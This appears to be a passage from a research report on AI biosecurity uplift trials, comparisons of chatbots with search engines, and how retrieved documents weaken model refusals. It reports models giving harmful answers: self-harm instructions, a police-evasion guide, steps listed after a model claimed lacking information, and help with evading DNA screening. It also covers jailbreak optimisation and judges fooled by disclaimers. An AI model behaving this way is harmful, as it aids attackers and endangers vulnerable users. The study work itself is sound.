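In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that AI was not yet creating completely new biological threats (Fortune, 2025). The company was instead concerned that its models would soon help people with little training make known ones.

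Anthropic's safety rules distinguish between the same two dangers. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It concluded the same about Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, again with some uncertainty.

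Anthropic had teams of experts use Mythos 5.2, released in November, on demanding research tasks, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

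Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that the model probably falls short of the higher threshold. He is less confident in the method, because the scores rise a little with each model and he doubts the tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

OpenAI tested this more directly on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a description by the company quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). Two leading experts on pandemics tried to get ideas for existing and new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might at an early stage. The experts concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

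That finding concerns new combinations, which are supposed to be easier than working inventions, and it is somewhat reassuring. But it comes from only two people, OpenAI has published no details for security reasons, and a specialist with more elaborate prompts might have got further. It also contrasts with the working electronic devices and the results on black holes. One possible reason is that a model can check a circuit by simulation or a derivation by calculation, while a biological idea needs laboratory testing.

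Models may be better at producing accidental hazards than deliberate threats. The pandemic experts found the model weak at devising creative or novel threats, but a cleaning tip can hurt someone without being creative or meant as a threat. None of these tests covered household products.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment, also found no distinct jump in the model's biological abilities. It did find that an early version, tested without OpenAI's separate filters for biological content, rarely refused requests about evading DNA-order screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout.

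## Do chatbots lead to more harm than search engines?

Whether chatbots lead to more harm than search engines depends on who is harmed, and for most kinds of harm there isn't enough data to tell. In trials, language models helped novices far more with biology problems on a computer than with laboratory work. Members of the public who asked a chatbot about medical symptoms made no better decisions about what to do than people who used their usual sources. These trials measured scores and decisions but did not count injuries.

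### Accidents, misuse and self-harm

In an accident, someone who means no harm, such as a person cleaning a bathroom, gets hurt by trusting an answer. In deliberate misuse, the user wants to hurt other people. In self-harm, the user is also the victim and may not have decided whether to go through with it.

| | Accident | Deliberate misuse | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is hurt | The user or their household | Other people | The user |
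| What search offers | Attached warnings, several sources | Friction, because information is scattered | A crisis helpline above the results, friction |
| What a chatbot offers | Tailored caution, follow-up questions | Refusal | Refusal, a reply to what the person wrote |
| What a chatbot can make worse | Wrong instructions that sound certain | Step-by-step help and troubleshooting | Long private conversations, detailed instructions |

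In preventing accidents, a chatbot's main advantage over a search engine is that it can tailor its caution to the user's situation. A search engine receives a few words and usually can't ask what they are for. A chatbot can ask, as the specially trained model did when it checked whether a user meant to mix a disinfectant with a toilet cleaner. It can also respond when the user mentions a strange smell or a cough, whereas someone using a search engine has to think of a new query. Refusing is less useful for preventing accidents, because a person who only wants to unblock a drain and gets no explanation may try another website or guess.

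Search has the advantage of showing several authors at once, so a careless tip may stand next to a poison centre's warning.

Search engines hinder deliberate misuse mainly through *friction*, the time and effort it takes to find documents, judge which are right and fill the gaps between them. A chatbot can do much of that work in one answer and then help when something goes wrong. It can also refuse, which search engines seldom do, but refusing protects people only to the extent that the same information is hard to find elsewhere. In 2023, Bing Chat declined to say where to buy fentanyl online, but an illegal pharmacy was still one click away.

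Friction may matter most for self-harm, because many suicidal crises pass and a delay can save a life. A search engine can show a helpline to everyone who types certain words, but it can't reply to the person. A chatbot can refuse to describe methods, ask whether the person is safe and suggest someone to call. But it can also give detailed instructions along with a warning to "be careful", as Grok 4 Fast often did in tests.

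Researchers can't ethically assign people in a crisis to a chatbot or a search engine, so a randomised trial is hardly possible. Case reports and simulated conversations can show that chatbots sometimes fail badly, but not whether they fail more often than search engines.

### Marginal risk

A chatbot that gives dangerous information doesn't necessarily make the world more dangerous, since the user might have found the same information anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore ask how much risk a model adds to what already exists, and call this its *marginal risk*. In its simplest form,

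marginal risk = risk with the model − risk with existing tools

They wrote about intentional misuse of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and mentioned web search as an existing tool. The same subtraction works for closed chatbots and for accidents.

A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little risk. People could already make fake sexual images with Photoshop, but image models that anyone can adapt made it much easier for those without special skills to make them of a particular person. Kapoor and colleagues judged this added risk to be considerable.

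Their method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They acknowledge that the method covers only risks that someone has thought of and doesn't weigh the added risk against a model's benefits.

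According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. For a developer, testing whether a model answers a dangerous question is much easier than finding out what the person asking would have achieved with a search engine.

A randomised trial can estimate the difference directly. Researchers give some participants the internet alone and others the internet plus a language model, then compare the results. They usually call any improvement *uplift*.

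### The early trials of 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts who got the model used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed five written tasks on the stages of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which tools each person had used.

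Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with 100 participants the trial could detect only very large effects. Answers also became slightly more complete, possibly in part because models write a lot of text, while people who search don't always write down everything they find. Dangerous information was easier to find online than OpenAI had expected, which leaves less for a model to add.

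*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a similar test at RAND, an American research organisation. Fifteen teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well, according to the summary in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64, meaning chance alone would often produce a difference that large). RAND concluded that the models of the time had not measurably changed the risk of such an attack.

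A trial with fifteen teams could easily miss a moderate effect, and the models dated from summer 2023. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest. They also tested only written answers, so they didn't measure whether participants could carry out their plans.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people do physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Participants received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no instruction in the biology.

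Seventy-six of them were randomly assigned to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries on search pages. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. These models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests, so the trial shows what the models could do but gives little evidence of what the public versions would have allowed.

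The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was far from significant, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Active Site, which ran the trial, makes the same point about "one or two lucky participants" in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

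Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Most of the other measures leaned towards the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and more of the AI group than the internet group reached 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help may therefore have slightly lowered the chance of success, had no effect,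 or more than doubled it.

The chatbots seem to have made it easier to get started. People who had them requested their first laboratory materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

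Few groups run trials like this. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argues that the cost is less of a barrier than people assume.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that poor choices of materials and methods contributed to the result, which some readers had taken as proof that only hands-on experience makes laboratory work succeed. They and others at SecureBio and RAND went through the chat records and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many had also requested wrong pieces of DNA. Only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41%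 of the 29.

The models had often given wrong advice at this stage, which requires no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial might show more uplift. The 41% is probably an upper limit, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

As models become more accurate, accidents should become rarer and help for attackers should improve. More then depends on whether the models refuse.

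### Larger gains on computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a trial published in the same month as the laboratory study, found a very different result. In the trial, 57 people without much biology experience worked on difficult problems on a computer, in some cases for up to 13 hours. The problems came from eight test sets relevant to biosecurity. Participants with access to models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the test sets had results from experts, who had no AI help and 15 to 30 minutes per question. The participants with models beat the experts on three of those four.

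The two trials used many of the same models, so the models don't explain the difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the trials, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. A language model can produce the answer that completes a computer task, but in the laboratory someone still has to make that answer work with pipettes and living cells.

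Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information from the models, despite the safeguards. Refusal worked poorly, though the participants were working on test questions, many of which a developer may reasonably let a model answer. The models often scored higher on their own than the people using them did, so many participants were not getting the best available help.

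### Plans for attacks

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, asked 527 people with limited scientific training to write complete plans for hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Some used an ordinary search engine, some used an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released, and some planned with the search engine on one day and revised the plan with the model on another. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tools the participants had used.

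Uplift counted as material only if the model improved both new and revised plans by a statistically significant amount of at least a tenth of the grading scale. The model met that standard only for radiological plans. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and a repeat test showed no material uplift.

The trial shows why measuring marginal risk requires a comparison group. Gupta and colleagues also had experts judge the quality of the instruction in the plans made with the model. The experts rated it as equal to an expert's in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones, and the share passed the threshold for concern in all four fields. But the comparison with search confirmed a material difference in only one field. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the ratings are predictions about what would have worked.

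Some developers now compare a new model with another model instead of with search. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices used Reflection's model, Beam, and ten used the rival model Kimi K3 to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial is weak evidence for this conclusion because it had only 20 participants and no group that used the internet alone. It was better suited to comparing the two models, though one extreme result made that comparison uncertain too.

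Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If five successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10%, no single release looks alarming, but together they raise it by about 61%.

### Health questions

The most direct comparison for ordinary users is a test that had no human participants. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) tested Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and seven language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether wearing masks prevents COVID-19. Software classified each of the top 20 search results as answering yes, no or neither.

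The models answered about 80% of the questions correctly, while 50% to 70% of the search results gave the correct answer. Much of that gap comes from pages that gave no clear answer, since 80% to 90% of the pages that did answer were right. Still, simulated users who skipped the unclear pages generally did worse than the models.

One simulated user stopped at the first page with an answer. Another compared three answers and went with the majority, but did no better. This weakens the idea that a choice between several documents protects people, at least when readers only follow the majority. A real reader might also notice that one page comes from a hospital and another from a shop that sells the treatment.

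The models were less consistent than their average accuracy suggests. Changing the wording of the prompt could lower a model's accuracy from 90% to 75% or less. GPT-4 scored only 68% on one set of 50 questions, even with the wording that usually worked best.

Fernández-Pichel and colleagues also gave five of the models passages from Google's results, a simple form of RAG. On one set of questions, this raised an old GPT-3 model's accuracy from 36% to more than 70%. On questions about COVID-19, which the models already answered well, four of the five did worse with the passages. Most of the differences were not significant. The models almost never failed when all three passages were right, and did much worse when all three were wrong.

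All of these models are now old, and yes-or-no questions leave little room for either a warning or a dangerous instruction.

### People deciding what to do about symptoms

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial of chatbots with human users. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, read descriptions of imaginary patients, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

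When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The comparison group was just as good at choosing the action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, compared with people using the models. All groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

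Much of the loss occurred in the conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them and found that in 16, the user began by giving only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user supplied more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. Follow-up questions helped some people, but many models of the time apparently didn't ask enough of them. Models named a relevant condition in about two thirds of the conversations or slightly more, but users often left it out of their final answer.

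The wording of a message could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms. The model correctly told one to get emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave someone in the UK part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The trial undercuts the assumption that a model that passes medical exams will automatically help the public, but it doesn't show that chatbots harm patients. Participants read about a student's headache, whereas someone with a real headache can describe it better and has far more reason to follow up. The models tested were also much weaker than those of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar gap in biology between how models perform alone and how they perform with users. Closing this gap would help patients but increase biosecurity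 risks.

### Why an error rate is not an injury rate

A more accurate tool can still injure more people. A rough estimate of the number of injuries is

injuries = N × e × h

where *N* is the number of questions people ask, *e* is the share of wrong answers, and *h* is the chance that a wrong answer leads to an injury. The table uses invented numbers.

| | Questions | Wrong answers | Injuries per 1,000 wrong answers | Injuries |
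|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 1 million | 15% | 1 | 150 |
| Chatbot with equally harmful errors | 1 million | 10% | 1 | 100 |
| Chatbot with errors twice as harmful | 1 million | 10% | 2 | 200 |
| Chatbot that people ask twice as often | 2 million | 10% | 1 | 200 |

The studies of health questions mostly measure *e*, while *h* depends on what the errors are. GPT-4 answered that evening primrose oil may help with eczema, which contradicts the medical consensus but would probably cost a patient little more than the price of the oil. Telling someone with bleeding around the brain to lie down could kill them, but an accuracy score counts each of these answers as one error.

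Some wrong answers even err on the side of caution. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues asked models whether bleach can prevent COVID-19 and marked answers such as "No, bleach should not be ingested" as wrong, because disinfecting surfaces with bleach can stop the virus. Such an answer lowers a model's accuracy score but may keep someone from drinking bleach.

An error from a chatbot could be more harmful than one from a search engine if the user sees no second source, or if the answer includes every step. It could also be less harmful if the model adds a caution or detects a problem in the next message. No one seems to have measured which effect is larger.

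The number of questions is just as hard to interpret. If people ask twice as many questions because a chatbot makes asking easier, they will get more wrong answers, but whether this causes more harm depends on what they would have done otherwise. They are probably worse off if they would have called a doctor, but may well be better off if they would have guessed.

For deliberate misuse, rare successes matter more than the average outcome. Suppose that 100 people attempt an attack and each has a 1% chance of succeeding without AI, so one succeeds on average. Multiplying that chance by 1.4, the central estimate from the laboratory trial, adds an average of 0.4 successful attacks. Multiplying it by 2.62, the upper end of the trial's range, adds about 1.6. Either increase would be trivial for kitchen accidents but could be catastrophic for attacks with a pandemic virus. The trial was too small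 to detect a doubling, so it can't offer much reassurance about the worst cases.

Search, the comparison group, is changing too. Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries, and Zhang and colleagues told participants to switch to a view of Google without them. This makes for a clean test, but many people who search now see a generated answer first. The harm chatbots add compared with today's search could be smaller than in these trials, because search has taken on some of the same risks.

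No study appears to have measured injuries per million questions for chatbots or search engines. Researchers would need to know how many people asked about something dangerous, what answer they got and what happened to them afterwards. Search and AI companies have the questions and answers, but hospitals and poison centres see the injuries, as in the bromide case. Prevented injuries are even harder to count, because someone who reads a warning and avoids the danger has no reason to tell anyone.

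## Does answering from retrieved documents make a model safer?

Retrieved documents can make a model's answers more accurate, but they don't reliably make it better at refusing harmful requests. In several experiments they made models worse at this, even when the documents were harmless. The evidence that retrieval makes models safer is therefore much stronger if "safer" means fewer factual errors than if it means fewer answers that help someone do harm.

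### Fewer factual errors

RAG improves accuracy most when the retriever finds the right text. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 1,000 harmless questions. Without documents, the models answered 4% to 10% correctly. With a passage that contained the answer, they got 82% to 92% right. When distracting passages accompanied the useful ones, as often happens in a real search, they got only 20% to 33% right.

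Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found a smaller gain with a small Llama model. Letting it look things up on Wikipedia raised the average quality of its factual answers from 2.15 to 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Retrieved documents can also make answers worse. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model on questions about well-known people and things, such as which team Colin Kaepernick played for. The model got 83.7% right from stored knowledge, and about six percentage points less with retrieved passages. It was instructed to answer only from the passages, so when the retriever didn't find the answer, the model didn't give answers it knew. With passages on unrelated subjects, it answered none of 147 questions.

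RAG therefore helps most with facts that a model hasn't learned, if the retriever finds them. Like any gain in accuracy, this can prevent accidents but also helps attackers.

### Harmful questions answered from Wikipedia

An and colleagues tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions from nine existing collections, covering 16 kinds of risk from malware to fraud. For each question, a standard keyword search retrieved five paragraphs from a set of about 20 million from English Wikipedia. Each model answered once without the paragraphs, once with instructions to use only the paragraphs, and once with permission to use both the paragraphs and its own knowledge. Another model, Llama Guard 2, labelled the answers safe or unsafe.

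Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions when it answered without documents and 9.2% when it had them. The number of risk categories with unsafe answers rose from 7 of 16 to all 16. Letting the model use its own knowledge made hardly any difference.

The documents themselves were the obvious suspect. An and colleagues had two models check them, then reviewed the flagged ones by hand. Only 5.3% of the sets of five paragraphs contained a harmful answer to the question, mostly about malware. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time with those sets and 7.9% of the time with the other 94.7%. Its overall rate is therefore

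0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

Safe documents account for 7.5 of the 9.2 percentage points, or about four fifths of the unsafe answers.

That share depends on how rarely Wikipedia contained answers to these questions. If a fifth of the sets had contained a harmful answer and the two rates had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been 12.6%, and only half of the unsafe answers would have come from safe documents. A collection of technical manuals could well contain more answers to dangerous questions than Wikipedia does.

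The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for seven of the eleven models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B (version 0.3) | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

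The last three are the exceptions among the eleven. Zephyr was already so unsafe that documents changed little overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust, and its rate with safe documents stayed below 1%.

An and colleagues think Gemma-7B's slight apparent improvement in safety with safe documents is misleading. The model probably avoided some harmful answers because it was bad at using documents. On harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it was right only 42.5% of the time and refused 22.2% of the time, often claiming that the documents contained nothing relevant. The other models got 64% to 78% right and refused less than 5%.

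### How harmless paragraphs lead to harmful answers

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when provided with safe documents. The models sometimes used information from the documents for a harmful purpose, and sometimes added harmful material from their stored knowledge despite instructions to use only the documents.

Without documents, Llama-3-8B refused to write a guide to escaping the police in a car chase. It wrote the guide after receiving five paragraphs on subjects including the history of car chases, a wartime fighter plane and a wanted bank robber. Most of the advice came from the model's stored knowledge, but one paragraph mentioned GPS trackers that police use to follow fleeing cars, and the model suggested that the driver use them to get away.

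That suggestion makes no sense, so an unsafe label doesn't mean the instructions would work. The guide also recommended considering surrender, and the model ended it with its own warnings that fleeing from the police is illegal and can kill people.

A second example was a request for a political speech that would mislead the public about issues such as climate change. The documents included explanations of why people deny climate change, and the model seems to have used some of those reasons as arguments.

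An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to answering from documents, because it mostly teaches models to refuse questions asked without them. Summarising documents is a different task, and a model that has started on it may draw on everything it learned in training to give a helpful answer. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, but they found that a single document was enough to change a model's behaviour and that more documents made harmful answers more likely.

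A model that sticks to its documents on harmless questions can still go beyond them elsewhere. In another test, An and colleagues paired harmless questions with random paragraphs, so a model relying only on the documents should have got nothing right. Phi-3 Medium still answered 28.8% correctly, evidently from stored knowledge, while Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly. Llama-3-8B had followed the instruction to rely on the documents almost perfectly in that test, but it filled the guide to car chases with its own ideas.

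Retrieved documents did weaken one kind of attack. An and colleagues used software to find prompts that got Llama-3-8B to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, with no documents in the input. Most of these prompts failed when documents were added. Prompts optimised with documents in place worked better, but adding the attack text to a question could change which documents the retriever found, which made the attack less reliable.

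### Agents that decide when to search

In the experiment by An and colleagues, the retriever ran for every question. Yu and colleagues tested agents, in which the model decides whether to search and what to search for. They built the agents on four small open models and GPT-4o-mini, and let them search Wikipedia or the web.

The researchers also tried to prevent harm with two instructions. Before searching, the agent had to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns and, if necessary, change the query or explain why it couldn't go on. After writing its answer, it had to check it for mistakes and ethical problems.

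The table shows the percentage of SafeArena's 250 harmful tasks that each model refused. Yu and colleagues built two kinds of web agent, and these results are for the one that used the same software as the Wikipedia agent.

| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, extra instructions | Web | Web, extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 62 | 68 | 67 | 65 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 82 | 65 | 75 | 62 | 79 |
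| Gemma 3-4B | 88 | 63 | 79 | 61 | 79 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 57 | 70 | 57 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 68 | 70 | 57 | 73 |

Every model refused less often with retrieval. The extra instructions raised refusals in eight of the ten comparisons, but never quite back to the original level. The margins of error are 6 to 12 percentage points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Refusing less often doesn't always mean doing more harm. On another set of harmful prompts, the extra instructions lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate from 85% to 76% when it retrieved from Wikipedia, but its average safety score rose slightly, from 4.76 to 4.84 out of 5. Both changes could be due to chance.

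In Yu and colleagues' two tests for harm, retrieval weakened the models' safety training, but most of the training's effect remained. The tests compared agents with "uncensored" copies of the models, which had their refusals deliberately disabled and ran without retrieval. The four open models' agents, without the extra instructions, had better safety scores than the uncensored copies in 22 of 24 comparisons and were only slightly worse in the other two. Yu and colleagues' broader claim, that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than uncensored models without retrieval, is true of some of their tests for social bias.

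Refusal rates fell less in larger models. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, refused 82% of the SafeArena tasks on its own and 24% with Wikipedia. The largest, with 27 billion, refused 91% on its own and 70% with Wikipedia.

Yu and colleagues disagree with An and colleagues about the effect of the number of documents. A single document caused most of the change in their Llama agent's safety, and searching up to four times, with ten documents each time, made little further difference. More accurate searches didn't make the agent less safe either. This suggests that something besides the documents' content contributes to the change. An agent is also instructed to search and answer, which may compete with its training to refuse. The experiment changed the instructions and the documents at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

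The Llama agent with web access scored 4.45 for safety on 250 harmless prompts, and the bare model scored 4.39. The difference is not significant, so retrieval doesn't seem to make answers to harmless prompts more dangerous, though this result comes from a single small model. None of the studies tested questions about mixing household products.

### Documents with the answer and documents without it

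Indira Saravanan and Fraser designed their benchmark to separate the possible causes. A language model wrote harmful questions from Wikipedia articles that contained the answers, and the experiments used 346 of them, on subjects from explosives to fraud. Each question came in four conditions:

- no documents
- an article that contained the answer
- articles on the same subject that did not contain it
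- random articles on harmless subjects such as birds and gardens

They gave the models the articles directly, because a poor retriever might miss the dangerous article and make a system look safer than it is.

Accuracy and harm were separate measures. An answer to a harmful question counted as accurate if it contained the specific information in a reference answer, even if it also included warnings. It counted as harmful if at least two of three automated judges labelled it unsafe. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful questions that were accurate, so lower is better.

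| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Same subject, no answer | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Harm was lower than accuracy, but it also peaked, for every model, when the model had an article containing the answer. Answers were safest with random articles. With articles that were on the subject but didn't contain the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful as without documents, or less so. Phi was slightly more harmful, though its harm was still very low, and only Qwen became clearly more harmful.

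In one case, Qwen responded that the articles did not contain the information, but then listed steps anyway. With random articles, it responded only that the information was missing.

With articles on the subject, Qwen's accuracy rose only from 15.9% to 17.3%, but its answers became clearly more harmful. Many of the additional harmful answers apparently lacked the expected information and may have been wrong, too general or dangerous in some other way.

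The results with random articles suggest that not every long text weakens a model's safety training. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) also found that web pages on the subject of a harmful request made answers more harmful, even when the pages warned against the act. Pages on other subjects did not have this effect.

Models that were better at using documents to answer harmless questions tended to give accurate harmful answers less often (a correlation of −0.70), perhaps because the more capable models also had better safety training. There were only five models, though, so this correlation could easily be a coincidence.

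### Two kinds of refusal

Refusals look equally safe in a table of results whether the model refused because the request was harmful or because the documents lacked the answer.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked Phi-4 how a certain text describes causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, the model said that discussing such harm was inappropriate and suggested contacting the authorities. When given random articles, it said that the documents were about gardening and plants and didn't mention the text. The second refusal didn't object to the request, so the model would have lost its stated reason for refusing if the collection had contained the right article.

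Models generally refused for lack of information more often when given articles on the subject, and more often still when given random ones. These refusals explain part of the good result for random articles. A company that sees few harmful answers from its own RAG system therefore can't tell from that number alone whether the model is cautious or its documents lack the answers.

An innocent user who is refused also learns much more from being told what the danger is than from being told only that the documents don't mention the subject.

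A language model sorted the refusals in this study, and its labels matched those of human annotators about 85% of the time. Most of the mismatches were answers that the humans did not consider refusals. These answers included a statement that the answering model had no documents on the subject, followed by information from its stored knowledge.

A third possibility is that the model couldn't produce a usable answer. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, had small models read web pages and answer harmful requests in Chinese or Hindi. An automated check classified only 40.0% of the harmless answers as genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model blamed language difficulties or wrote something generic or incoherent. A model that is harmless for this reason may become more dangerous as its language skills improve.

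Documents can cause unnecessary refusals too. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes models that refuse harmless questions because some of the retrieved text is harmful. A higher refusal rate with documents could therefore mean the system has become less useful without becoming safer.

### Judges that disagree

All these harm rates depend on which judge decides what is harmful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared their three automated judges using Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement. One pair scored 0.66, and the other two scored only 0.47 and 0.48.

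Some of the disagreement comes from the judges' rules. ShieldGemma, Google's judge, flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud, while WildGuard flagged 16.2%. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and fraud doesn't fit easily under any of these.

In other cases, the judges labelled accurate answers safe. Some of these answers described historical events or non-violent crimes, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser think the judges should probably have flagged them. In others, the model gave details of a harmful technique but added that they were for educational purposes only. The judges seem to have given some credit for this disclaimer, although it didn't change the details.

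*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026) tested this weakness by adding safety warnings to harmful scientific answers and leaving the rest unchanged. StrongReject, a widely used scoring method, then rated the answers 54% less harmful on average. A study that relies on such a judge could find that a system has become safer when it has only added warnings to equally harmful answers.

People don't agree much better when they have to give a single verdict. Li and colleagues asked three doctoral students with expertise in the subjects to rate the overall harmfulness of 173 answers, and the students' agreement was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57). When the students gave separate ratings, alpha rose to 0.81 for how workable the instructions were and 0.77 for how much danger the answer added to what is already public.

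Comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Indira Saravanan and Fraser's judges disagreed about many individual answers, but their labels generally showed the same pattern across the four conditions. An and colleagues relied on a single judge, which agreed with a second one on 85% of answers. Long answers pieced together from documents are harder to label than short refusals, so safe answers mislabeled as unsafe could account for part of the increase they found. They probably don't account for all of it, because the unsafe answers that An and colleagues read included plainly harmful ones, such as the guide to car chases.

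### Why the benchmark only partly agrees with the earlier study

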